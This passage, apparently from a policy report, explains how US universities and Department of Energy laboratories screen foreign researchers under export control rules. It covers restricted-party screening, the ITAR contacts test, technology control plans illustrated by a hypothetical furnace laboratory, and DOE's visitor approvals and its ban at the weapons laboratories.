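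A screener who needs more information marks the match for further action. If the screener suspects the match is real, or can't decide, they send it to the export control office. Berkeley Lab halts the transaction until that office finishes its review. A check can take three days to two weeks, according to UMBC's *Restricted Party Screening FAQ’s*. That is short compared with the wait for a license, but long enough to disrupt a last-minute visit.

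Sometimes the list entry contains too little information to show whether it refers to the person being screened. Under the Southern Illinois University System's *Export Control Procedures* (2018), the person then signs a statement that they are not on any prohibited list, and the office keeps it with a copy of their passport, driver's license or visa. The statement is weak evidence, since someone on a list would have reason to sign it too. Its main use is to show later that the university tried to check.

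A country warning can also appear when the name has no match. Berkeley Lab staff must refer the case if the warning concerns a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran or North Korea. For other countries, they may usually go ahead unless they are sending items or information.

After the first check, the program rescreens the name every day and emails the original screener if a new match appears. Berkeley Lab recommends adding a group address for each division so that alerts still reach someone after the screener leaves. Arizona lets screeners turn rescreening off for one-time visitors and for the former institutions of job candidates. That saves work, but the university won't get an alert if the government later lists a new employee's former institution.

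A clean result means only that the program found no close match on the lists. If a military institute recruited the postdoc last month, their name would not be on any list yet.

### Nationality and substantive contacts

Under the deemed export rule, a person's conduct matters only once officials review a license application, and sometimes even good conduct cannot help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which argues that AI companies should vet staff by their contacts and conduct, notes that the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals.

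Section 126.18 of the ITAR, which the State Department added in 2011, takes another approach. It lets foreign companies, governments and international organizations that already have permission to receive US defense articles share unclassified ones with employees who hold other nationalities. It does not apply to US universities. Before 2011, companies abroad had to collect information about employees' nationalities and countries of birth, and the State Department acknowledged that this was a large burden and conflicted with foreign privacy and labor laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).

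The employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have employees sign nondisclosure agreements and screen them for "substantive contacts" with listed countries, which include China and Iran. According to the eCFR, these contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its nationals or agents, business relationships, a residence there, salary from there, and continued allegiance to it. Nationality alone does not bar an employee, but the State Department presumes that an employee with substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries poses a risk of diversion, unless it decides otherwise. The employer must keep its screening records for five years.

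The same section also has an exemption based on nationality. Employers do not have to screen an employee for contacts if the employee's only nationalities are those of NATO or European Union members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, though a nondisclosure agreement must usually be in place. The contacts test is for employers whose domestic laws prevent them from using that exemption.

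Suppose two engineers work for a defense company in Canada. One holds Canadian and Chinese citizenship, left China at age four and has no ties there. The other holds Canadian and French citizenship and flies to Shenzhen every month for paid consulting. Under the nationality exemption, the company can share drawings with the second engineer but not the first. The contacts test gives the opposite result, which seems much closer to the actual risk.

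Under the contacts test, a strict employer could exclude most immigrants from China without mentioning nationality, because an engineer who phones a parent in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with a Chinese national. DDTC calls the test a discretionary standard and lets a company that is still unsure ask for advice as a last resort. The test also requires employers to ask about travel, money and family, which is far more intrusive than looking at a passport. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate may have to disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

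### Does nationality predict who passes technology on?

Critics of country-based rules often point to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated aim was to stop economic espionage and technology theft that benefited China. But many of its cases against academics concerned researchers accused of hiding from US agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding.

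Many of these cases failed. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee, was the twelfth professor of Chinese origin or descent to face charges and the first to go to trial, according to CSET's *Professor acquittal*. The judge acquitted Hu in September 2021, finding no evidence that he had collaborated with a Chinese university on his NASA-funded work. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) counted seven failed prosecutions of researchers by then, including five that prosecutors dropped over a two-day span. In January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen of MIT after prosecutors concluded they could not prove them, as Thomas (2022) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

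The Committee of 100 (2021), an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, sponsored a study of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act. MIT Technology Review reported that 46% of the defendants had allegedly acted to benefit people or entities in China, while 42% had allegedly stolen secrets for American businesses. The Justice Department had claimed that 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Defendants of Chinese descent received average prison terms of 27 months, compared with 12 months for those of Western descent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*. Part of that gap could be because the defendants of Chinese descent were charged with more serious offenses.

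This is good evidence that prosecutors suspected too many innocent people, but weaker evidence against the deemed export rule. Prosecutors mostly accused these academics of concealing ties, not of releasing controlled technology. The rule also would not have singled them out as Chinese. Hu was a Canadian citizen, so the EAR would have treated a release to Hu as an export to Canada. Chen was a US citizen, so the rule did not apply to Chen.

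Defenders of a focus on China can point to some guilty verdicts that, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022), involved clear economic espionage and technology theft. Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor who now represents accused scientists, said in ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative* that China was not the only country stealing trade secrets but was doing so more aggressively than others. Another defense is practical, since a licensing rule concerns where technology may end up, and a university can check a passport but cannot investigate someone's loyalties.

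Both sides can be right, because a group can be much more likely to offend than others even though very few of its members do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 foreign researchers would pass on controlled technology, but one in 1,000 from a particular country would. Its citizens would then be ten times as likely to do so as foreign researchers overall, yet excluding them all would turn away 999 harmless researchers for each offender. Nobody has published reliable figures for the real rates.

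Exclusion can also do harm. In the 1950s the United States detained and deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communist sympathies, and Qian went on to build China's missile program. Donovan (2026), a former White House research security official, uses the case in *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem* to argue that shutting people out can give a rival the talent the government feared losing. Donovan also writes that prosecutors have found it hard to prove in court that concealment led to espionage. One case can't show how often exclusion backfires, but there is broader evidence of harm to research. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that life scientists who had worked with China published less after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties.

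Nationality is therefore a reasonable trigger for a closer look but a poor basis for the final decision. EAR licensing works roughly this way, although a long wait for a license can in effect exclude the applicant. The ITAR's denial policy excludes people openly. Universities could not easily assess individuals themselves, because an export control office has a résumé, a screening result and a supervisor's opinion, while the government usually holds any evidence of secret payments or contact with a foreign intelligence service.

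## Technology control plans: rooms, computers, people and records

The university now knows that the full furnace manual needs a license for China, and it knows which members of the laboratory are Chinese citizens. It still has to keep those people away from the manual in a room where everyone works side by side. Universities do this with a technology control plan (TCP), a document that specifies who may access a controlled technology, where, on which computers, and how the university will check.

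### When a university writes a plan

A plan can replace a license. If neither is workable, the university may have to turn the project down, according to Michigan State University's *Export Compliance Program Manual* (2022).

An institution with a license still needs a technology control plan, because the license covers only one person. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), BIS tells each applicant to upload a plan showing how it will keep the technology from people the license does not cover.

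Some plans are prompted by a project's contract or data rather than by a particular foreign researcher. Michigan State may require one when a contract limits publication or bars foreign staff, since the work then falls outside the fundamental research exclusion. Marquette University's *Technology Control Plan Process* is mainly for projects with controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not secret but that the law requires people to protect. The triggers in the University of Oregon's *Technology Control Plans* also include a researcher from a heavily sanctioned country using technology on campus, and a foreign national getting administrator rights on a high-performance computer. Oregon tells its staff that it never writes a plan because it suspects a specific person.

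### Who drafts it and who is responsible

The export control office usually drafts the plan with the principal investigator (PI), the professor who leads the project. At Michigan State, the PI, the department chair, the dean and everyone named in the plan then sign it. If the project has publication limits, participants may also have to acknowledge that the limits could affect their ability to publish or finish a thesis.

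Texas A&M University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)*, a template for EAR projects, divides the work among four people. The PI alone chooses who joins the controlled part of the research, approves access to rooms and files, and reports suspected breaches. The export administrator classifies the items, confirms each participant's status, applies for licenses and keeps the records. A facilities manager looks after locks, and a computing manager accounts. All four sign a statement acknowledging that they could be personally liable for an unlawful disclosure.

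The PI has to take on much of the responsibility because export office staff are rarely in the lab. The PI recruits the students, hands out the keys and decides what the group discusses. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette makes the PI responsible for implementing and following the plan, with its export control officer assisting.

A principal investigator (PI) acting alone would control access poorly, because few professors know the control list and a professor with a deadline has a strong incentive to let a talented student get on with the work. Texas A&M therefore requires two approvals, one from the PI on whether the person is needed and one from the export administrator on whether the law allows access.

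### Management commitment

BIS looks for six elements in a plan that supports a license application: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The list, in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, dates from before 2013, but universities still organize their plans around it.

Under the first element in its guidance on *Export Compliance Programs (ECPs)*, BIS asks senior managers to support compliance publicly and provide enough resources for it. On campus, the usual evidence of this is a dean's signature, which takes little effort.

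Control over funding is a better sign. The University of Texas at El Paso does not release funds to an export-controlled project until it has approved the plan, according to the internal audit report *Export Controls* (2025). In July 2025 the university also began suspending access to project funds when people had not done their training, which its export control officer found very effective.

### Physical security

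The physical part of the plan is meant to stop unauthorized people from seeing or handling anything that would reveal controlled technology. The simplest way is a separate locked room. The template in the University of Colorado Boulder's *General Information for Technology Control* describes such a room for ITAR materials. The PI requests access for each person in writing, and a sign on the door restricts entry to US persons. Project members clean the room themselves or escort the custodians, and the room has its own shredder or disposal bin. Colorado Boulder also suggests project badges and a log of everyone who enters and leaves. For high-risk cases, the University of Pittsburgh recommends telling the campus police where the material is and whom to call after a breach.

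Unlike keys, card readers record each entry and let the university cancel a card without getting it back. Neither method stops an authorized person from holding the door open for a colleague.

Few university groups can spare a whole room for one project. Texas A&M discourages shared laboratories for controlled work but accepts that they are sometimes unavoidable. The PI can then divide either the space or the time. Dividing the space means storing controlled items in locked cabinets and screening the bench where people use them. El Paso's export control officer suggests solid blinds or a secure room inside the laboratory. Dividing the time means reserving certain hours for controlled work. During those hours Texas A&M keeps everyone else out and may put a temporary sign on the door until someone has locked the controlled items away. The University of South Alabama's *Technology Control Plans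 Best Practices* also lists not doing the controlled research as an option for PIs.

Labels help people who have forgotten the details. Colorado Boulder requires clear markings on controlled information, and Texas A&M's plans list each controlled item with its serial number, ECCN and reason for control. Visitors need a separate procedure because they haven't had the training. Before showing foreign visitors around a laboratory, a Michigan State researcher must confirm that it contains no export-controlled technology and contact the export control office.

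Universities can easily make these restrictions broader than the law requires. Colorado Boulder's suggested door sign cites both the ITAR and the EAR and limits entry to US persons. Elsewhere in the template, the university acknowledges that EAR restrictions depend on the technology and the person's citizenship. A single door rule is easier to enforce, but it excludes people the law would admit.

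### Information security

Texas A&M keeps controlled files in a separate, marked directory on a dedicated server. Each approved person has a password, and only some can change files. Nobody except possibly the PI may open the files on a personal laptop, and nobody may copy them to a USB drive or take a laptop containing them abroad.

Named accounts matter because of the rule against giving a password to an unlicensed colleague. BIS also applies this rule to the person who uses the password, since authorization is required for an act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". If five people share one account, the university also can't tell which of them opened a file.

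BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if the sender secures it with end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard and some other conditions hold. The ITAR have a similar provision, and in the text reprinted by JD Supra, encryption counts as end-to-end only if no third party receives the means of decryption. An ordinary cloud folder fails that test if the provider holds the keys. Using the folder can still be legal, but the university then has to know where the servers are and who can read the files.

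Administrators are harder to restrict than other users because they can usually open any file on a system, whatever its permissions. On shared systems, the University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Technology Control Plans* require that only US persons act as administrators, that the system log what users do, and that someone back up the logs. An administrator who never opens a controlled file has not received a release, but the university would have trouble showing that without a reliable log. Backups make it harder for an administrator to alter the log unnoticed.

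This part of the plan should also cover conversations about controlled information. Colorado Boulder limits them to authorized people in places where nobody else can listen. If a thesis there uses ITAR-controlled results, the student, the advisory committee and everyone at the defense must be US persons or have a license.

### Enclaves for controlled unclassified information

Projects with CUI must usually meet a longer set of computing requirements, SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for organizations outside the federal government that hold such information. These cover areas such as access control, incident response, maintenance, physical protection and supply chain risk. Organizations describe how they meet the requirements in a system security plan. A blank template by CMU (2024) has 17 families of requirements and is 67 pages long.

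Universities don't want to apply these requirements to every student laptop, so many build an enclave, a separate set of servers and accounts that meets the standard so that the rest of the campus network does not have to. Researchers log in and work there, and the files stay inside. The University of Colorado's *Highly Confidential Highly Critical System Information Security Standard* illustrates the controls for such systems, which include giving users only the rights they need, locking idle sessions and reviewing audit logs.

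SP 800-171 overlaps with the deemed export rule, but it protects data from intruders and careless users and does not sort users by nationality. Even with a perfectly secure enclave, a university could make a deemed export by giving an account to a foreign national whose access required a license the university did not have. The rule can also cover material that the standard does not. The furnace manual belongs to a private company and was not written for the government, so it is not CUI and does not have to go in an enclave, though the university might put it there if the enclave already exists.

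An enclave also depends on someone noticing that a contract requires it. In *Research* (2022), auditors at the University of Texas at Arlington suggested that the university write down its practice of asking the security office about such agreements, and recommended that it develop training on handling CUI.

### Screening, training and self-evaluation

The personnel section of a plan lists the people with access and their citizenship, after the office has screened their names. Texas A&M asks for a passport, a birth certificate or a green card as proof that someone is a US person, and does not accept the Form I-9. Its template defines foreign nationals as people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, which wrongly includes refugees and people with asylum. Colorado Boulder makes the same mistake.

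Training usually has to come before access. At Texas A&M, nobody may use a controlled item until they have completed a basic course, received training on the plan itself and signed it. Keeping training up to date is harder. El Paso's auditors found that only 64% of the people who needed export control training were current, partly because the training system had failed to send some renewal notices and was still counting people on expired grants. After the university fixed these faults, the figure rose to 90%.

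Self-evaluation means that the university checks whether people are following the plan. Michigan State conducts periodic audits, and UMBC has a form for people to certify each year that they have followed their plan. Certification takes little effort, but a PI who forgot to report a new student will probably forget again when signing the form.

### A plan for a laboratory of twelve

Suppose the furnace laboratory has twelve members. Seven are US citizens, one has a green card, and one is a German citizen who needs no license for this technology. The other three are the postdoc, a doctoral student from China and a visiting scholar from India. In this example the technology needs a license for both countries, and none of the three has one. The project starts in September and lasts two years.

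In August the export office and the professor write the plan. They could follow Colorado State University's *Technology Control Plan* (2019) and begin with a general plan for the laboratory, covering its location, equipment and ordinary security. They would add a shorter part for this project, listing the reasons for control and the people involved. The next controlled project would need only its own short part and a check for overlap with this one.

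They then decide what each person needs.

| Item | Who may reach it | How the laboratory controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace, closed and running | All twelve | No export restriction |
| Operating chapter of the manual | All twelve | Separate file, approved by the export office |
| Rest of the manual | Professor, laboratory manager, one US doctoral student | Encrypted folder with three named accounts |
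| Drawings of the heating elements | Professor and laboratory manager | Paper copies in a locked cabinet |
| Furnace opened for repair | The three people with manual access | Reserved hours, door sign, closed blinds |
| Experimental results | Anyone | None, because the group will publish them |

Nine members could lawfully read the whole manual, but only three need to. Giving access to fewer people reduces the chance of a mistake. It also makes the plan less socially awkward, because most of the US citizens, like the postdoc, don't have full access.

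In September all twelve take the training and sign the plan, including the three who are unlicensed. Those three need to know that they must stay away during repairs, from seven to nine on the first Monday of each month, and what to do if a controlled page reaches them by accident. Boston University's *Acknowledgement of Technology Control Plan* requires people who receive ITAR data by mistake to report it within 24 hours, and the same rule would suit this laboratory. The professor also splits the weekly meeting so that everyone discusses results first, and then the three people with access stay for any discussion of the furnace's design.

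In January the research takes a new direction, and the professor wants the postdoc to overhaul the furnace. The university applies for a license and attaches the plan, and nothing changes for the postdoc until the license arrives. If the wait matches the 210-day median in the CSIS survey, that will be in August, almost a year into the project.

When BIS approves the license, the export office amends the plan and the postdoc gets the folder's fourth account. Under BIS's standard conditions, the postdoc certifies in writing that they understand the license and will get any authorization the EAR require before passing on the technology. The university reports once a year on whether the postdoc's visa and employment have changed. The license is valid only while the postdoc's visa and work authorization are, so the plan should record when they expire. BIS warns that employers often report "no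 change" when a document has expired.

The Chinese doctoral student still has no license, and the postdoc's license does not allow the two of them to discuss overhaul. This rule is easy to break because they have the same citizenship, may well speak the same language at lunch, and could reasonably assume that a license for one Chinese citizen covers the other.

When a new doctoral student joins in the second September, the professor tells the export office before handing over a key. The office checks the student's status, adds them to the list, arranges the training and issues the revised plan with a new number and date.

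When the project ends, the furnace company collects the furnace and its drawings. The computing manager closes the accounts and erases the folder, including backups. Colorado Boulder prefers wiping a whole device to deleting single files. Michigan State tracks each plan's end date so its office can close the file and document that the researchers returned or destroyed what they had to. The export office keeps the classification, the list of people, the signed forms and the license for at least five years. The postdoc still knows how to overhaul the furnace, and the university can only remind them of what they signed.

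### How plans fail, and who notices

Such a plan would most likely fail when a new student arrives, because it relies on the professor remembering to report them. El Paso's auditors tested seven plans and found that all had incomplete staff lists. The office couldn't reliably screen or train people it didn't know about. The unlisted people may have been US citizens, so the finding doesn't show that controlled technology reached the wrong person. In one project, foreign nationals were working without the sponsoring agency's approval on file.

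The export office can find an unreported student by comparing the plan with other records. El Paso's office got access to the university's personnel database for this purpose in July 2025, though a month later it was still working out the right query. It also decided that PIs should confirm their lists every semester. Personnel records can miss unpaid visitors and students on outside fellowships, so comparing the plan with door records would be a useful second check.

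Door records at El Paso also showed that in four of the seven projects, people from outside the project could enter rooms where controlled research took place. The export control officer replied that most of this research only requires blocking the view of the data. That is a fair reading of the rule, because entering a room is not a release. But closing a blind leaves no record, so nobody can check a year later whether it was closed.

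People can also keep their access after they leave. UT San Antonio's *Offboarding Audit* (2026), which covered staff generally, not just those on controlled projects, found eight former employees whose door cards still worked. The university normally cancels cards after an automatic report from its account system. Legal and other holds on these employees' accounts had blocked the report, and the auditors found no evidence that the departments had notified the security office themselves.

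Computer logs can reveal a shared password, for example when the laboratory manager's account opens the manual while the manager is on vacation. But logs help only if someone reads them, and they would show nothing unusual if a colleague used the password at the manager's desk during working hours. Requiring a second login step on the user's own phone makes sharing less convenient.

Problems with a plan can go unnoticed for years if nobody reviews it. The University of Texas at Austin's *Confidential Data Control Plans* (2025) is an audit of related plans that protect confidential research data. The auditors visited nine laboratories and found that their computing generally complied, but they rated the university's process for writing and monitoring the plans ineffective because nobody consistently tracked updates, closures or compliance. Careful researchers can apparently keep data safe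 without much supervision, but the university had no dependable way to identify them. The simplest remedy is to give each plan a renewal date, so that overdue plans appear on a list. Universities don't always act on audit findings, though. An earlier audit at the University of Texas at El Paso found that the university had not carried out a previous audit's recommendation about its control plans.

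The group meeting is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose someone asks why the furnace overheats, and the laboratory manager answers by sketching the heating elements on a whiteboard in front of all twelve members. Nobody opens a door or changes a file, so unless someone photographs the board, the only evidence is what people remember. BIS tells organizations that discover an incident to stop the transaction at once and investigate, and it strongly encourages them to disclose violations voluntarily. But the university would discover this incident only if someone in the room recognized the sketch as controlled and was willing to report a colleague.

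## How national laboratories approve and badge foreign visitors

A university writes a control plan when someone notices controlled technology, but the Department of Energy's (DOE) 17 national laboratories start by reviewing the visitor. A French physicist who wants to spend a week at one of them discussing results that will soon appear in a journal needs approval before arriving, even if nothing in the discussion is on a control list.

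DOE Order 142.3 sets the rules. The current version, the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), dates from March 31, 2026. It defines a foreign national as anyone without US citizenship or nationality, so it covers green-card holders and refugees, whom the export rules treat like citizens. Laboratories do not need approval for public events, emergency crews, or deliveries and personal visits in areas open to the public. Published information is also exempt, but someone who comes on site to discuss it must still follow the site's procedures.

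These rules can also apply on university campuses. From late 2017 to December 2019, the department exempted universities doing fundamental research, provided the foreign nationals did not enter the department's facilities. According to Berkeley Lab, some DOE offices and laboratories responded to the end of that exemption by adding a clause to their grants and contracts that may require recipients to supply information about foreign nationals on the project.

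### One assignment, from request to close-out

Suppose the furnace project moves to a DOE laboratory that does no weapons work, and the laboratory wants to host the Chinese postdoc for two years starting September 1.

The postdoc first needs a host, a laboratory employee who understands the work, acts as the postdoc's contact, and reports anything suspicious. The department classes China as a "country of risk", and nationals of such countries may not host one another. Its definition of a national includes anyone who was born in the country, is a citizen of it, or works for an organization based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai is therefore Chinese at the laboratory, though Canadian under the EAR, and could not host the postdoc without becoming a US citizen. When a person has ties to several countries, the department applies its rules for the country it treats most strictly.

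The laboratory then enters a request in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), the department's database. The request lists the information or technology involved, the areas the postdoc will enter, the reason, the DOE program that benefits, and the start and end dates. A form for visits to the department's headquarters, *HQ Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments*, also has fields for the visa type, passport number and issuing country.

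Because of the link to China, the postdoc also fills in a longer questionnaire. It covers ten years of work, all higher education, doctoral advisers, past citizenships, publications and coauthors, patents, and current funding. It also asks about money from the Chinese government in the last seven years, service in China's military or intelligence agencies, and close relatives who work for the Chinese government. This resembles the ITAR's test of substantive contacts, except that the laboratory collects the answers for the government to check. A Norwegian researcher would submit a résumé and sign a statement that it is true.

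Next, specialists review the subject to decide whether the work needs an export license and whether it is a "sensitive subject". Sensitive subjects include export-controlled technology, certain unclassified nuclear and infrastructure information, and research areas restricted in the department's risk matrix. The matrix lists emerging technologies that the department wants to protect but that no other control covers. Geraldine Richmond, a former DOE under secretary, gave artificial intelligence, quantum technology and battery science as examples of areas the laboratories consider very risky. At Berkeley Lab, according to its *Sensitive Subjects* page, anyone without US citizenship who will have access to a sensitive subject must go through review before starting any work.

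The postdoc's assignment counts as a sensitive subject because of the furnace manual. DOE approval does not replace the BIS license, so the laboratory has to allow time for both.

The department also runs an "indices check", asking other agencies whether they hold information about the postdoc. CustomsMobile reprints the statutory definition, which refers to information from the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI, including evidence of crime or espionage. Like a clean result in restricted-party screening, a clean check means only that nobody has recorded a problem. A local counterintelligence officer advises on the request and consults a list of organizations that the department considers an intelligence risk.

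Who makes the final decision depends on the country and the subject.

| Request | Who decides | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian citizen, ordinary research in ordinary areas | Laboratory director or a delegate | Four years |
| Chinese citizen, research not restricted in the risk matrix | Laboratory director or a delegate | Two years |
| Chinese citizen, research restricted in the matrix | An under secretary or a designee | Two years |
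| Iranian citizen without a green card | The energy secretary, the deputy secretary or an under secretary | Two years |

The first two rows assume that the department's local office has delegated its approval power to the laboratory, which it is allowed to do. Every approver must be a US citizen. For research that the matrix restricts, the local office must first agree to pursue the request, and the laboratory must explain how the postdoc's work would benefit the United States. If the laboratory and its counterintelligence officer disagree, the case goes to the head of the local office and can then go to an under secretary.

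Approval can change during the assignment. The postdoc must report a new employer within 30 days. If the laboratory learns something relevant to the risk, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access. If it suspends access, it has 45 more days to make a final decision.

The postdoc's approval ends after two years, or when their visa status ends, if that is sooner. The laboratory has 15 days after the last day of access to record the outcome and the actual dates in FACTS. If it wants the postdoc to stay, it submits another request, and a new indices check is due because each check is valid for two years.

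### Areas, badges and accounts

DOE sites have several kinds of security area. Anyone may enter a General Access Area, such as a visitor center. A Property Protection Area, which often contains ordinary laboratory buildings, has a boundary and access controls to protect government property. Stricter areas include those where staff handle classified material, and people without a security clearance need an escort there. Even the Norwegian researcher needs a completed indices check to enter an area stricter than a Property Protection Area, and the approval then lasts no more than two years.

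Order 142.3 leaves escort rules to each site's security plan and contains no rules on badges. At Jefferson Lab (2021), a physics laboratory in Virginia, US and foreign guests request access under the same guest policy, and foreign nationals must also meet additional rules. The laboratory therefore has a record of its American guests as well, which a campus control plan usually provides only for people on a controlled project. Some badges, called "Local Site-Specific Only," work at one site. Auditors who reviewed these badges at the Savannah River nuclear site in July 2026 found that the contractor generally followed the badging rules, apart from a gap in substance abuse testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE watchdog flags security-badge issues at Savannah River Site* (2026).

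Remote access also requires approval. If the postdoc goes home to Beijing for a month and wants to log in to the laboratory's data from there, the approval and any export license must cover that. The order doesn't specify how laboratories should open and close accounts, but a laboratory can set an account to expire on the same date as the approval.

The rules are looser for user facilities, which are large shared instruments such as X-ray sources that outside scientists apply to use. At most of these facilities outside the weapons laboratories, the department exempts research under a user agreement from the risk matrix review. Chinese users still need a completed indices check before starting, but users from other countries on the department's sensitive list can start while theirs is pending.

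### A host, an end date and one record

The laboratories have three things most campuses lack. One is a named host for every foreign visitor. On a campus, a professor is responsible for a controlled project, but often no specific person is responsible for a visiting scholar whose work is uncontrolled. A host has much the same incentives as a professor, but does not approve the visit request alone. Each site must also keep the number of visitors per host reasonable.

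A visitor's access to a laboratory also has an end date from the start. A campus plan usually stays in force until someone reports a change, which is partly why auditors keep finding incomplete staff lists. Researchers at a laboratory have a strong reason to remind it when their approval is about to lapse, but nobody on a campus loses anything when a staff list goes out of date.

The third is a single record. FACTS holds the person, place, purpose, dates and decision together, while at a university several offices each hold part of this information.

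Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained at a February 2025 hearing that someone refused by one laboratory could simply apply to the next. FACTS records denials and keeps biographical records that other requests can reuse, so the second laboratory should be able to find the refusal, though the order doesn't require it to reach the same decision. Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, described a harder case at the same hearing. A Chinese national used a job at a DOE laboratory to move to quantum research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and DOE had to call Commerce to warn it.

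A university could assign hosts and end dates fairly cheaply. Copying the laboratories' full review would cost much more, because universities have far more foreign students and staff than the laboratories have foreign visitors, and universities have no counterintelligence office to run the checks.

### How many people come, and how long approval takes

DOE publishes few figures on foreign visitors, and most of those available come from senators who want tighter rules. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), the record of the February hearing, Cotton puts the total at 40,000 for the latest year with data, and Dabbar puts the number of Chinese and Russian scientists at about 8,000.

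In fiscal year 2024 the laboratories approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting green-card holders. For 2025, a letter published by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026) cites DOE data showing that Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits, had 1,300 long-term research assignments and held 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

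These figures are hard to compare. Visits and assignments in 2025 total 3,200, the same as the 2024 figure, but the 2024 figure may include employees. The 8,000 probably includes people whom the later counts leave out. The 5,000 counts uses, and one scientist could account for many of them. After a similar request in 2024 got no answer, Senator Ernst's office (2025) asked the department for yearly totals by country and the number of visitors it had checked for counterintelligence risks.

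The department rejects about 10% of requests, according to Paul Doucette of Battelle, a nonprofit that helps run eight of the laboratories. This shows that approval isn't automatic, but it doesn't show whether the department rejects the right people.

There is also no good public figure for how long approval takes. DOE recommends entering a request at least 45 days before the start date, so the postdoc's should be in FACTS by mid-July. Congress has said the background reviews should take 15 days. An export license takes much longer. At the 210-day median in the CSIS survey, the laboratory would have to apply for one in early February.

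In 2010, the department stopped requiring the check first for most visitors from sensitive countries who would stay in open or property protection areas and see nothing sensitive, because it considered the requirement an unnecessary burden (Poneman, 2010, *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments*). The 2026 order requires it again for nearly all laboratory visitors from those countries, with the exception for user facilities.

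### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Congress has replaced case-by-case approval with a ban at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Since April 15, 2025, the laboratories have not been allowed to admit citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea except to public areas. The ban also covers weapons production plants and sites that support nuclear propulsion for the Navy.

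The Biden administration opposed an earlier version of the ban that covered China and Russia, arguing that a screening process already existed, as ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024) reported. Congress passed the ban anyway in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025.

PolicyRisk summarizes the exceptions to the ban, which doesn't apply to green-card holders, international nuclear inspectors, or people in certain exchanges under treaties. For anyone else, the energy secretary can grant a waiver, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that it serves national security and will reveal no classified data. The department must also have consulted other agencies about the risk, and the background review must have found no undisclosed military or intelligence ties. Because the certifications go to Congress,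 outsiders can't easily tell how many waivers the department has granted.

The postdoc therefore could not work on the furnace at Livermore without a waiver, even with a BIS license for the whole manual. A colleague of the same nationality who held a green card could work on it without a waiver, subject to the ordinary approval process.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the next year's defense bill contained new restrictions on nationals of the same four countries. The existing ban now appears in a different part of the US Code with much the same terms, so the bill seems mainly to have moved it.

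### Calls to bar Chinese citizens from every laboratory

Some senators want to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for a version with waivers, but it did not become law. In March 2025 Senators Cotton and Lee introduced the GATE Act, which would add Cuba to the four countries (for the House version, see House of Representatives, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, 2025). The sponsors say that Democrats on the Senate energy committee are blocking the bill (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026).

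On January 13, 2026, eleven Republican senators led by Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese nationals' access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology" without waiting for Congress (Cotton's office, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They were especially worried about the Genesis Mission, a program to use the laboratories for AI research.

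The senators argue in the letter that vetting isn't enough. They say that so many Chinese nationals come to the labs that DOE's counterintelligence office can't vet them all, that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and that the Chinese government can force scientists with no such links to hand over what they learned.

DOE has since tightened its rules without adopting the ban. In February it issued an intelligence order that also covers the foreign access program and adds mandatory counterintelligence requirements to contracts, according to GovWin's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026). It issued the revised Order 142.3 in March. Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again on June 23, complaining that the department had not substantially reduced the number of Chinese nationals. They also asked about remote users, because the department has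 found that thousands of them work with limited oversight. In August, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) reported that Congress was taking up the GATE Act. Under the bill, foreigners from the five countries would need clearance from both DOE and the FBI, and Congress would be notified of each waiver within 30 days.

The laboratories' side prefers screening visitors to banning them. In the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), Doucette called the access bans in the 2025 defense bills problematic because even the laboratories' work on nuclear deterrence depends on open research that attracts the best scientists. Doucette wanted the laboratories to manage risk rather than try to avoid all of it, and asked for better tracking systems and more reliable data.

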